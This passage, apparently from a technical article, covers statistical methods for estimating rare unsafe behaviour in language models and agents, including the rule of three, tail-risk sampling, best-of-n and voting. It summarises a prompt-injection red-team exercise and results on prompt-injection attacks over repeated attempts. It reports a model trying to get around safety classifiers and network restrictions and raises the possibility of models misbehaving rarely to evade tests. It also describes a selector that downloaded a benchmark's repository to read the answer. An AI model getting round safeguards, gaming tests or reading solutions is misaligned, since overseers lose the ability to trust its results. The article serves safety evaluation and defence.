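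The chance of even one failure matters most when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a customer's only backup. The expected number of failures is usually more useful for mistaken refunds. It is also more robust because it stays correct when failures cluster, provided p is the right average for the deployment.

### What zero failures can show

A test without failures doesn't prove that p is zero. It only makes high values of p implausible. If n independent samples are all safe, the largest p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

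(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the *rule of three*.

| Samples, all safe | 95% upper bound on p | Failures this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in the test raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

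Showing that a deployment will probably have no failures takes far more testing. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 future runs below 5%, p has to be below about 0.0005%, and showing that takes about 580,000 samples with no failures. That is 58 times as many runs as the deployment itself. Few teams can test an agent that many times, so they have to accept some expected failures, find a way to estimate p with fewer samples, or block the dangerous action another way, such as by removing the agent's permission to take it.

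The bound also assumes that trials are independent, an assumption that is easily broken. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% per email. But the assistant at first processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. After about 500 emails, it also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context. Many emails also came from the same people, and if each person counts as one trial, the bound rises to 0.15%. Both figures apply only to that mix of senders and to an assistant instructed not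 to reply.

### Why one average rate is not enough

As with pass^k, an average doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. If every prompt in a test has a 1% failure rate, about 63% of the prompts will fail at least once in 100 tries. If the average is still 1% but most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often, that share will be much lower.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such variation. It covers rates between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α / (α + β). Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%, but half of its prompts have failure rates below about 1 in 16,000. About 2.4% of its prompts have rates above 10%, and these few prompts produce nearly 40% of all failures. The table compares the share of prompts that fail at least once:

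| Tries per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50.2% |

A test with one sample per prompt can't distinguish the two cases, though they are very different for an operator. In the second case, an agent that runs the same instruction every night might fail once in decades or several times a month, depending on the instruction.

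Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this idea into a way to predict results at large numbers of tries. They average (1 − p)ᴺ over the Beta distribution to get the share of prompts that have failed at least once after N tries:

S(N) = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the formula simplifies to

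S(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Each tenfold increase in N therefore multiplies the share of prompts with no failure by 10^(−α). With α = 0.1, that factor is about 0.79, so the share falls slowly. (The paper says at one point that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

To use the formula, a tester draws n samples per prompt, fits α and β to the number of failures on each prompt, and extrapolates from the share observed at n:

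S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n / N)^α

Feng and colleagues checked this on 159 harmful requests with twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests with at least one success in 1,000 tries. Their mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is 1,000. The naive method is less accurate because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries can never succeed. In one combination, the true share was 88.0%, while the naive method predicted 65.4% and their method predicted 88.9%.

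The fit worked for a tenfold extrapolation, but longer extrapolations are less certain. The values of α and β also describe one set of prompts, so a tester who fits them to a public benchmark can't assume they hold for a company's own traffic.

### Ten thousand samples per request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how much a few samples can miss. The researchers took 313 harmful requests with no attempt to disguise them, and drew 10,000 responses to each from five open models at T = 1. They also collected one greedy response per request. A fine-tuned judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

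| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. The share of its responses that were harmful could be tiny. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

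The columns differ in both temperature and number of samples, so the rise from 1.6% to 74.0% isn't purely an effect of drawing more samples. A single sample at T = 1 would be a fairer baseline.

Errors by the judge also complicate the estimate. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a request that never produced a harmful response would still have a 63% chance of counting as harmful. The result for Olmo 3 7B puts a rough limit on the judge's error rate. Even if judging errors caused all of its 17.9%, the rate would be about 1 in 50,000. The same rate would account for at most about 18 points of Llama's 74, unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama's style of response.

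### A cheaper estimate

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. This method draws from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the difference. It has three steps:

1. **Build less safe versions of the model.** The researchers compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing this direction makes harmful responses more likely, without any further training.
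2. **Choose a version that stays close to the original.** The altered model's token probabilities can be mixed with the original's, or the original can take over after the first few tokens. Using 10% of the requests, the researchers select the combination that should give the least noisy estimates.
3. **Sample, judge and reweight.** They draw 1,000 responses per request from the chosen version. Each harmful response counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it.

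The estimate for a request is

p ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ [P_original(xᵢ) / P_altered(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where k is the number of responses and h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful response with probability 0.01% and the altered model gives it with probability 20%. Each time it appears, it gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 samples it should appear about 100 times, and 100 × 0.0005 / 500 gives back the correct 0.01%. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response at all.

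For most requests, the estimates from 1,000 samples agreed closely with those from 10,000 direct samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. The comparison excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful responses, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. Direct sampling is imprecise at low rates, since ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no practical amount of direct sampling could check.

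The method can miss harmful responses that the original model can produce but the altered model rarely does. It also requires access to the model's weights, so the companies that make Claude and Gemini can use it but their customers can't. The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The researchers give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but didn't test them.

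Because these estimates took less compute, it was possible to study how a request's wording affects the risk. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewrite. A tester with limited compute may therefore learn more from taking a moderate number of samples for each of many wordings than from taking 10,000 samples of one.

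The researchers also used these estimates to predict the highest failure rate among n new requests. If a share F of tested requests has a failure rate at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher rate is 1 − Fⁿ. Predictions from 30% of the rewrites closely matched the results for the other 70%. Because the split was random, both groups probably included rewrites of the same request, which made the task easier than predicting a company's future traffic.

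### When to stop sampling

One approach is to keep sampling until the estimate stops changing much. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, drawing 100 samples per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. Estimates changed little after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Broadwater suggests stopping once the estimates reach a chosen tolerance, but leaves a formal rule to future work. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) gives the same range, but it is a shorter paper from the same project and so is not independent evidence.

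This rule is reasonable for common failures but unsafe for rare ones, because an estimate of zero looks stable. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples will show no failures. A tester who stopped after those 50 samples could rule out only failure rates above about 6% for that prompt.

It is better to choose the highest acceptable failure rate first and calculate the number of samples from it. For a limit of 1%, the tester plans 300 runs and accepts the agent only if all of them are safe. The tester can stop after a failure, because the agent has already failed the test, but should not restart the count without changing the agent. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing one such test, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

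The longer paper also shows why testers should be careful when interpreting a gap between a benchmark score and a repeated-sampling result. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 with three samples per prompt, yet failed on 19.5% of outputs with 100 samples per prompt. The extra samples can't explain this, because the expected average is the same for any number of samples. Part of the gap exists because the benchmark gives half credit to replies that neither refuse clearly nor provide harmful content. Even with that half credit, the labels from the larger test imply a score of only 0.88, so the two tests probably also judged replies differently.

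The definition of a failure matters more as the number of runs grows. If only clearly harmful replies count, Gemma's failure rate is 5.4%, which implies about 5,400 failures in 100,000 requests. If replies that don't explicitly refuse also count, the number of failures rises to about 19,500.

### One estimate, one setting

A failure rate estimated from samples applies only to the temperature and truncation setting used to draw them. In the three-token example at T = 1, a tester using top-p of 0.95 could draw 10,000 samples without seeing compliance, and the rule of three would correctly give an upper bound of 0.03% for that setting. With top-p of 0.999, about 200 of 10,000 samples would comply.

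Truncation can also make the scaling law overestimate failures. Under a Beta distribution, every prompt has some chance of failing, so the predicted share of failing prompts keeps rising with N. If truncation makes failure impossible on some prompts, the real share will level off, and a curve fitted at one setting may predict failures that can't happen at another.

The effect of temperature can't be assumed either. Broadwater's shorter paper reports that failure rates rise with temperature, but the longer one finds them broadly stable from T = 0 to T = 0.8 for three of the four models, while the rate for GPT-OSS 20B falls from about 8% to 3%. Importance sampling may reduce the computation needed to compare settings, because someone with the model's weights could reuse the same responses and recalculate how likely each one is at a new temperature or top-p. The tail-risk study didn't include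 this method, and the estimates would become noisy if the settings were far apart.

### Whether anyone asks 10,000 times

For chatbots, it is fair to object to such tests on the grounds that no real user sends the same request 10,000 times. Most people ask once, and a persistent attacker would probably do better by changing the wording than by repeating the request. A harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 tries may also contain little that a search engine wouldn't find.

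The objection is much weaker for agents. If 500 copies of a support agent each handle 20 tickets a day under the same instructions, the company runs the model on similar prompts 10,000 times a day without anyone trying to cause harm. The copies also share a model and often the same data, so an input that triggers a failure in one may trigger it in many at once. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes more of them happen at the same time.

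Automatic retries can give a model more chances to comply with a forbidden request. Suppose it complies 2% of the time, and the agent's software treats a refusal as an error and retries up to five times. The chance of compliance within six attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. Retrying only after network errors doesn't have this effect. Testers should find out what triggers a retry and include the retries in the test.

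Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 10,000 runs of 50 completions each would contain about 50 such attempts. The observed rate was lower, but the true rate could be higher because monitoring can miss attempts.

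A model might also deliberately misbehave only rarely, to avoid being caught in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluates whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely. If a model could do this and recognise tests, the rule of three would no longer apply, because test runs and deployed runs would have different failure rates.

### Results by number of attempts

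Some laboratories now report how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat describes such results for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

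These figures show the same variation as the Beta example. If every attack had an independent 17.8% chance on each attempt, the success rate would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts and almost 100% long before 200, so some attacks or targets must have been much harder than others. Later attempts may also have been better than earlier ones, since Anthropic's tests for Opus 5 used attackers who adapt. If the zero for coding came from 200 independent attempts in total, then by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

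The percentages are probably out of date. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was more robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.8, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. To use such results, an operator needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make before someone notices. If the agent reads one untrusted web page a week, the single-attempt rate is the better guide, but if anyone can email it thousands of times, even the figure for 200 attempts may be too low.

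## Testing agents that choose among several samples

When an agent draws 16 candidates for every task, a selection rule decides which one takes effect, whereas an attacker who tries 200 times needs only one success. Depending on that rule, the agent's unsafe rate can be far lower or far higher than the rate for a single sample. Testers therefore have to treat the number of candidates, the scorer and the rule for counting votes as parts of the system under test.

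### Best-of-n step by step

For a final answer, such as a reply to a customer, best-of-n works as follows:

1. The software sends the same prompt to the model n times, at a temperature above zero, and collects n complete outputs.
2. The scorer gives each output a number.
3. The software uses the output with the highest number and discards the others.

An agent can choose its next action in a similar way:

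1. The model reads the task and the record so far and proposes n actions, each a complete tool call.
2. The scorer, often a second language model, ranks the proposals.
3. The software carries out only the top-ranked action and adds the result to the record.
4. The process repeats with the longer record until the task ends.

Reranking follows the same steps but keeps all the candidates in ranked order, so the software can move on to the next one if the first fails a check.

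Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe and n = 16. The chance that at least one candidate is unsafe is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%. The scorer determines how often such a candidate wins:

| Scorer | Unsafe rate of the selected output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to safety | 1% | Safe and unsafe candidates are equally likely to win |
| Always ranks unsafe outputs first | 14.9% | One unsafe candidate is enough |
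| Always ranks unsafe outputs last | 10⁻³² | All 16 candidates would have to be unsafe |

Most real scorers fall in between. If the scores of safe outputs follow a bell curve, and the scores of unsafe outputs follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation, the unsafe rate is about 4%.

A system can also run a whole task n times and keep the best run. Each run needs its own sandbox (a closed copy of the environment). With 16 runs and no sandboxes, every run sends emails and changes files, and picking the best one doesn't undo the effects of the other 15. If 1% of runs are unsafe, the chance that at least one does harm is 14.9%, however good the scorer is. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that it is unclear how to get n sandboxes when an agent works on a user's own machine. Choosing between actions before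 carrying them out avoids the need for them.

### What the divergence bound leaves out

Researchers often describe how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected output, this takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then averages over the selected outputs. For best-of-n,

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

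With n = 16 and natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.84. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is very unlikely, as is usual for long texts.

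The bound depends only on n, so it is 1.84 for all the scorers in the table above, although their unsafe rates range from almost zero to 14.9%. A small divergence is not evidence that selection is safe, because raising the unsafe rate from 1% to 14.9% and changing nothing else requires a divergence of only about 0.27.

A different limit is more useful for rare failures. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n returns output y, assuming no two outputs have the same score:

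πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is y's original probability, so no output can become more than n times as likely. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lead to the same limit. With n = 16, a failure that occurs once in a million samples can occur at most 16 times in a million selections. This limit applies only when the single sample and the n samples are drawn at the same temperature. It does not cover a developer who replaces one greedy output with the best of 16 at T = 1, because that changes the temperature as well as n.

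### Over-selection

A score is an imperfect measure of quality, so some outputs score higher than they deserve. The better of two candidates usually wins, but among 1,000, a poor one may have a score inflated enough to beat all the good ones. As the number of candidates grows, the winner is more likely to be an output whose score is too high. This is *over-selection*, which many papers call reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which performance first rises with the number of candidates and then falls. Combining several scorers reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

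Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the fall occurs. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. At n = 2, accuracy improves if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large n, only the extreme high scores matter. Combining the two conditions gives four phases:

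| From n = 1 to n = 2 | As n becomes very large | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 100% | Steady improvement |
| Accuracy falls | Approaches 100% | Delayed improvement |
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 0% | Improvement, then decline |
| Accuracy falls | Approaches 0% | Steady decline |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four patterns for selection methods more generally.

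If both sets of scores follow bell curves, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct score at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose the averages differ by 2 and the correct scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, n* is about 23. If it is 1.5, n* is about 3,000. A modest change in the scorer can therefore move the turning point a long way.

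Yano and colleagues also propose a test for oversampling that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, the software fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the scores of correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the software estimates n*, stops sampling once it has drawn that many candidates, and uses the one with the highest score.

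They tested this on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, mostly in mathematics and coding, with 10,000 responses each. The table shows accuracy with one of the scorers, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model based on Qwen3:

| Problems | Stopping test | n = 32 | n = 512 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Off | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| All | On | 33.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Classed as reward hacking | Off | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
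| Classed as reward hacking | On | 15.7% | 16.3% | 8.6% |

The overall average kept rising while accuracy on one group of problems collapsed. The test limited this decline but didn't prevent it, and it saved 28% of the samples at the largest budget. It can't help an agent that draws fewer than 32 candidates.

The bell-curve condition alone is a poor predictor of a decline at a practical n. About 71% of cases met it, yet overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples with all four scorers in the paper's full table of results. None of these experiments measured safety, but the same reasoning applies if "safe" and "unsafe" replace "correct" and "wrong". Unsafe outputs that score lower on average can still be selected most often at large n if their scores vary more, and a tester who compares only average scores would miss this.

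### False acceptance when every candidate is bad

Over-selection is worse when few good candidates are available to outscore the bad ones. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studied *hard prompts*, on which the model rarely produces an acceptable output. A *false acceptance* occurs when the scorer rates an unacceptable winner as acceptable. If all of a model's outputs on a prompt are unacceptable and the scorer wrongly approves 2% of them, the chance of a false acceptance is 2% with one sample, 28% with 16 and 48% with 32.

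One experiment used a very small model trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the true scores. On 1,000 test prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32 samples. The average true score improved over the same range, so a tester who looked only at average quality would have missed the rise in false acceptances.

Rho and Lee trace the failure to how developers train reward models. People usually see two outputs and pick the better one, so the reward model learns to rank outputs but not to detect when both are unacceptable. Rho and Lee add an *outside option* that lets people reject both. The resulting reward model scores acceptable outputs above zero.

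A fixed threshold of zero would still let through more bad outputs as n grows, so they raise it with n:

τₙ = F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/n))

Here F(r) is the share of outputs on hard prompts that score r or less, and F⁻¹ converts a share back into a score. If 95% of single outputs score zero or less, the threshold for n = 16 is the score that 99.7% of outputs do not exceed. The chance that at least one of 16 candidates passes is then 5%, the same as for a single candidate with a threshold of zero. In the experiment, drawing up to two batches of 16 with these thresholds reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

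The setting differs greatly from agent work, but agents face hard prompts too. If every way to finish a task breaks a rule, the agent should stop or ask for help. An agent that relies on a scorer to pick the best available attempt will do so only if stopping or asking for help is among the candidates and the scorer ranks it above the others.

### Reranking an agent's actions for task success

The refund agent described earlier needs a manager's approval before it pays a £350 claim. Suppose it proposes several actions at each step, and the scorer rates only how much progress each one makes towards settling the claim:

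| Candidate action | Progress score | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £350 now | 0.95 | No |
| Ask a manager for approval | 0.60 | Yes |
| Ask the customer for a photo | 0.35 | Yes |
| Look up the order again | 0.20 | Yes |

The reranker picks the forbidden payment whenever it is among the candidates. If each proposal has a 2% chance of being that payment, an agent that draws one proposal per step has a 9.6% chance of making the payment within five steps. If it draws eight per step and reranks them, the chance is 55%. Testing the model's single outputs would not reveal this difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

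Bhandari and colleagues tested a real system of this kind on 89 terminal tasks. A generator model, either Qwen3.6-35B or K2-Horizon-375B, proposed four or eight actions per turn at T = 1.0 and top-p of 0.95. A stronger model, the selector, received the task, the record and the proposed actions, but not the generator's private reasoning. Its instructions were to choose the action most likely to make correct, genuine progress. They did not mention safety.

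Reranking eight candidates raised Qwen's pass rate from 47.5% to 55.2% and K2's from 73.3% to 76.7%, and both agents needed about half as many turns. The selectors chose more actions that edited files, ran tests or installed packages, and fewer that only read or inspected something. This shift could make an agent less safe if it needs to inspect a file before changing it.

The share of runs with "risky actions", as judged by a language model, did not change significantly when agents chose among several samples. It rose from 3% to about 4% for K2 and fell from 10% to about 3% for Qwen. But each model had only 36 baseline runs, so K2's 3% is about one run, and the study can't rule out a doubling of the rate.

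Reward hacking was also rare. Of 2,300 passing attempts, a judge classed 17 as reward hacking, 0.9% of those without a selector and 0.7% of those with one. In one case, the selector itself picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, on the grounds that the source code would probably define the expected answer. It then kept picking actions that downloaded the repository and read the solution. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a selector that judges actions only by progress can favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

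In another failure, the selector favored visible progress over correctness. For a task that required merging data, five of the eight candidate scripts used the required labels but didn't run immediately. The selector chose one that ran immediately but used the wrong labels, and the attempt failed. The agent had passed this task in all four runs without a selector.

### Adding safety to the scorer

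The obvious remedy is to score safety as well as progress. *LCO* (2026) contains a prompt that compares two agent runs and ranks safety above task completion. The prompt allows an agent to skip an unsafe part of the task, as long as it tells the user and completes the other steps correctly. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses the ToolEmu framework, which gives each run separate scores for safety and helpfulness.

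Keeping the scores separate matters because a weighted average can hide a violation. Suppose the refund scorer weights progress at 80% and safety at 20%, and rates safety as 0 for the forbidden payment and 1 for asking the manager. If their progress scores are 0.95 and 0.60, the payment gets 0.76 overall and the request for approval gets 0.68, so the software still chooses the payment. If the software removes unsafe candidates before ranking the rest, a high progress score can't make up for a violation.

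Such a filter also misses some unsafe outputs. Suppose 1% of the model's outputs are unsafe and the filter catches 90% of them, so that 0.1% of all candidates are unsafe and get through. If the main scorer's scores are unrelated to safety, about 0.1% of selected outputs will be unsafe. If it always ranks unsafe outputs first, the rate with 16 candidates is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, which is higher than the 1% for a single unfiltered output. A tester who knows only that the filter catches 90% of unsafe outputs therefore can't tell whether the whole system is safer than the model alone.

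### How voting amplifies the majority

Self-consistency voting chooses a final answer as follows:

1. The software draws n outputs from the same prompt at a temperature above zero.
2. It extracts the final answer or decision from each.
3. It groups matching answers and counts each group.
4. It returns the answer with the most votes.

In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the winner is

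ŷ = argmax_y Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if output i gives answer y and 0 otherwise.

The software can choose an agent's next action by voting on complete tool calls or on their parts. *AppCopilot* (2025) describes a system for operating mobile phones in which several agents each propose an action based on the same screen. They vote first on the type of action, such as a tap, and then on its details.

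If a decision has only two outcomes and each of five independent votes has probability p of being a violation, the chance that the majority chooses the violation is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The insider-trading test described earlier provides two real values of p, for one model at two temperatures:

| Violation rate of one sample | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 0.14% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
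| 53.3% | 56% | 63% | 75% |

Voting makes the model's more common decision even more common. It almost eliminates occasional violations, but makes violations more frequent when they are already the model's usual choice. Changing the temperature moved this model's violation rate from one side of 50% to the other, so the same voting rule could reduce violations at one temperature and increase them at another.

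When there are more than two possible answers, an answer can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents this as an advantage, since a correct answer with 30% of the votes can win if the wrong answers are scattered. It also states that voting improves steadily with more samples, but that holds only when the correct answer is the most common one.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that that condition often fails for small models on hard science questions. On most of the questions, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample, which the paper calls a backfire. Two warning signs that take little computation to check, agreement between samples and uncertainty about individual tokens, did not prevent this. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models on mathematics problems with five votes.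 An ideal rule that voted only when voting helped was 1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate as always voting and used less than a third of the computation. No real system has such a rule, because it requires knowing in advance when a vote will help.

### Correlated samples

The five-vote formula assumes that every case has the same violation rate. In practice, an average of 5.3% may combine many easy cases with a few on which the model usually breaks the rule. Suppose the rate is 80% on one case in twenty and about 1.4% on the others, which still averages 5.3%. A vote of five reduces the average only to 4.7%, because it raises the rate on the difficult cases from 80% to 94%. Samples can also fail together when the prompt they share contains a misleading document or malicious instruction.

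Agents seem particularly prone to shared errors. In the study of repeated runs described earlier, Mehta also tested voting over three complete runs, which raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Earlier studies of single answers found gains of 5 to 17 points. Mehta attributes the difference to early wrong actions that lead an agent down the same wrong path in most of its runs.

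Having the agents answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. Accuracy was 87–88% for every model except Gemini, compared with 74–82% for single runs, but 38–46% of questions received no answer. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point.

Mehta's agents used read-only search tools, so one run could not affect another. If several runs share a live database, their votes are no longer independent, and the runs that lose the vote may already have had real effects.

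### Ties, refusals and free text

The rules for counting votes can matter as much as the number of votes. With four votes and a per-sample violation rate of 53.3%, the chance of a 2–2 tie is 37%. The final violation rate is 36% if the software resolves ties by refusing and 74% if it resolves them by acting. *BARS* (2026) describes another option, which is to keep sampling until one answer has a clear majority and to give no answer if the sampling budget is too small to establish one. The system can then pass the case to a person. The version *BARS* uses with language models has no formal guarantee, so a tester would still need to measure how often it is wrong.

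Refusals are easy to undercount because a model can avoid a harmful action in several ways. Suppose an agent makes a forbidden payment in 40% of samples, refuses in 20%, asks for approval in 20%, and asks the customer a question in 20%. If the software takes a vote among five samples, counts these as four separate answers and breaks ties at random, it selects the payment about 51% of the time. If it counts the three safe responses as one group, it selects the payment about 32% of the time.

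Some systems remove abstentions before counting votes. *Aviary* (2024), which describes agents for scientific tasks, drops runs that failed or ended in "unsure". Dropping them is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, and voting raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both question sets tested. With a refund agent, the same rule could drop three refusals and leave two payments as a unanimous vote to pay.

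Comparing free-text answers requires a way to decide which ones match. *D-Mem* (2026) has a language model group three answers by meaning, so that "Jan 2023" matches "January 2023". If at least two answers match, it copies one of them word for word. A model used this way could also group two replies to a refund request, "I'll pay once the manager approves" and "I'll pay now", because both agree to the refund. Testers should therefore check how the model groups answers that differ only in a safety condition.

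Voting separately on the parts of an action can produce an action that no sample proposed. *AppCopilot* combines different screen positions by taking their geometric centre. If the proposed taps are on two different buttons, the centre could fall on a third. Similarly, separate votes on a payment's recipient and amount could combine the recipient from one proposal with the amount from another. Voting on the whole action is safer whenever its parts depend on one another.

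### Evidence on voting and safety

No published experiment seems to measure how voting changes the rate at which an agent refuses harmful requests or breaks rules while using tools. The closest studies use questions with fixed answers.

*SafeLawBench* (2025) found that majority voting improved the average accuracy of 18 out of 20 models on safety-related questions. The models that improved all had average accuracy above 49%, while one of the weaker models got slightly worse. This fits how majority voting works, since it selects a model's most common answer and so helps only when that answer is usually right. However, a model that knows the right answer to a safety question may not act on it, so these gains may not carry over to agents' behavior.

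Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured harm more directly in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 200 multiple-choice radiology questions on which a radiologist had marked the options that could seriously harm a patient. Voting over repeated samples, usually 20, changed average results by no more than one percentage point. In a separate test, three different models voted together. On about 6% of questions, all three chose the same wrong option, so voting could not have corrected the error.

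Low agreement was also a weak warning sign of dangerous answers. When a model answered without reference material, its average consistency score across repeated answers was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could cause serious harm. A threshold strict enough to stop most of the dangerous answers would also stop many correct ones.

A published majority-vote score may not show how well an agent would perform if it chose its actions by vote. For one tool-use benchmark, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses "majority vote" to mean whether most of an agent's runs ended in the correct state. Calculating this requires knowing the correct state in advance, so a deployed agent couldn't use it to choose an action.

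### How to test the whole system

1. **Record the selection rule.** Write down n, the candidates' temperature and truncation, the scorer's exact version and instructions, and any filter. For voting, also record how the software groups answers, treats refusals and breaks ties. Include what happens when no candidate is acceptable.

2. **Measure what the system actually does.** Run the complete system on the test cases and count unsafe final outputs or executed actions. Then run the same cases with n = 1 and the other settings unchanged, to see whether selection helps or harms. For the rule of three, count selections and not candidates. If 300 independent selections from 16 candidates each are all safe, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, even though the model produced 4,800 candidates.

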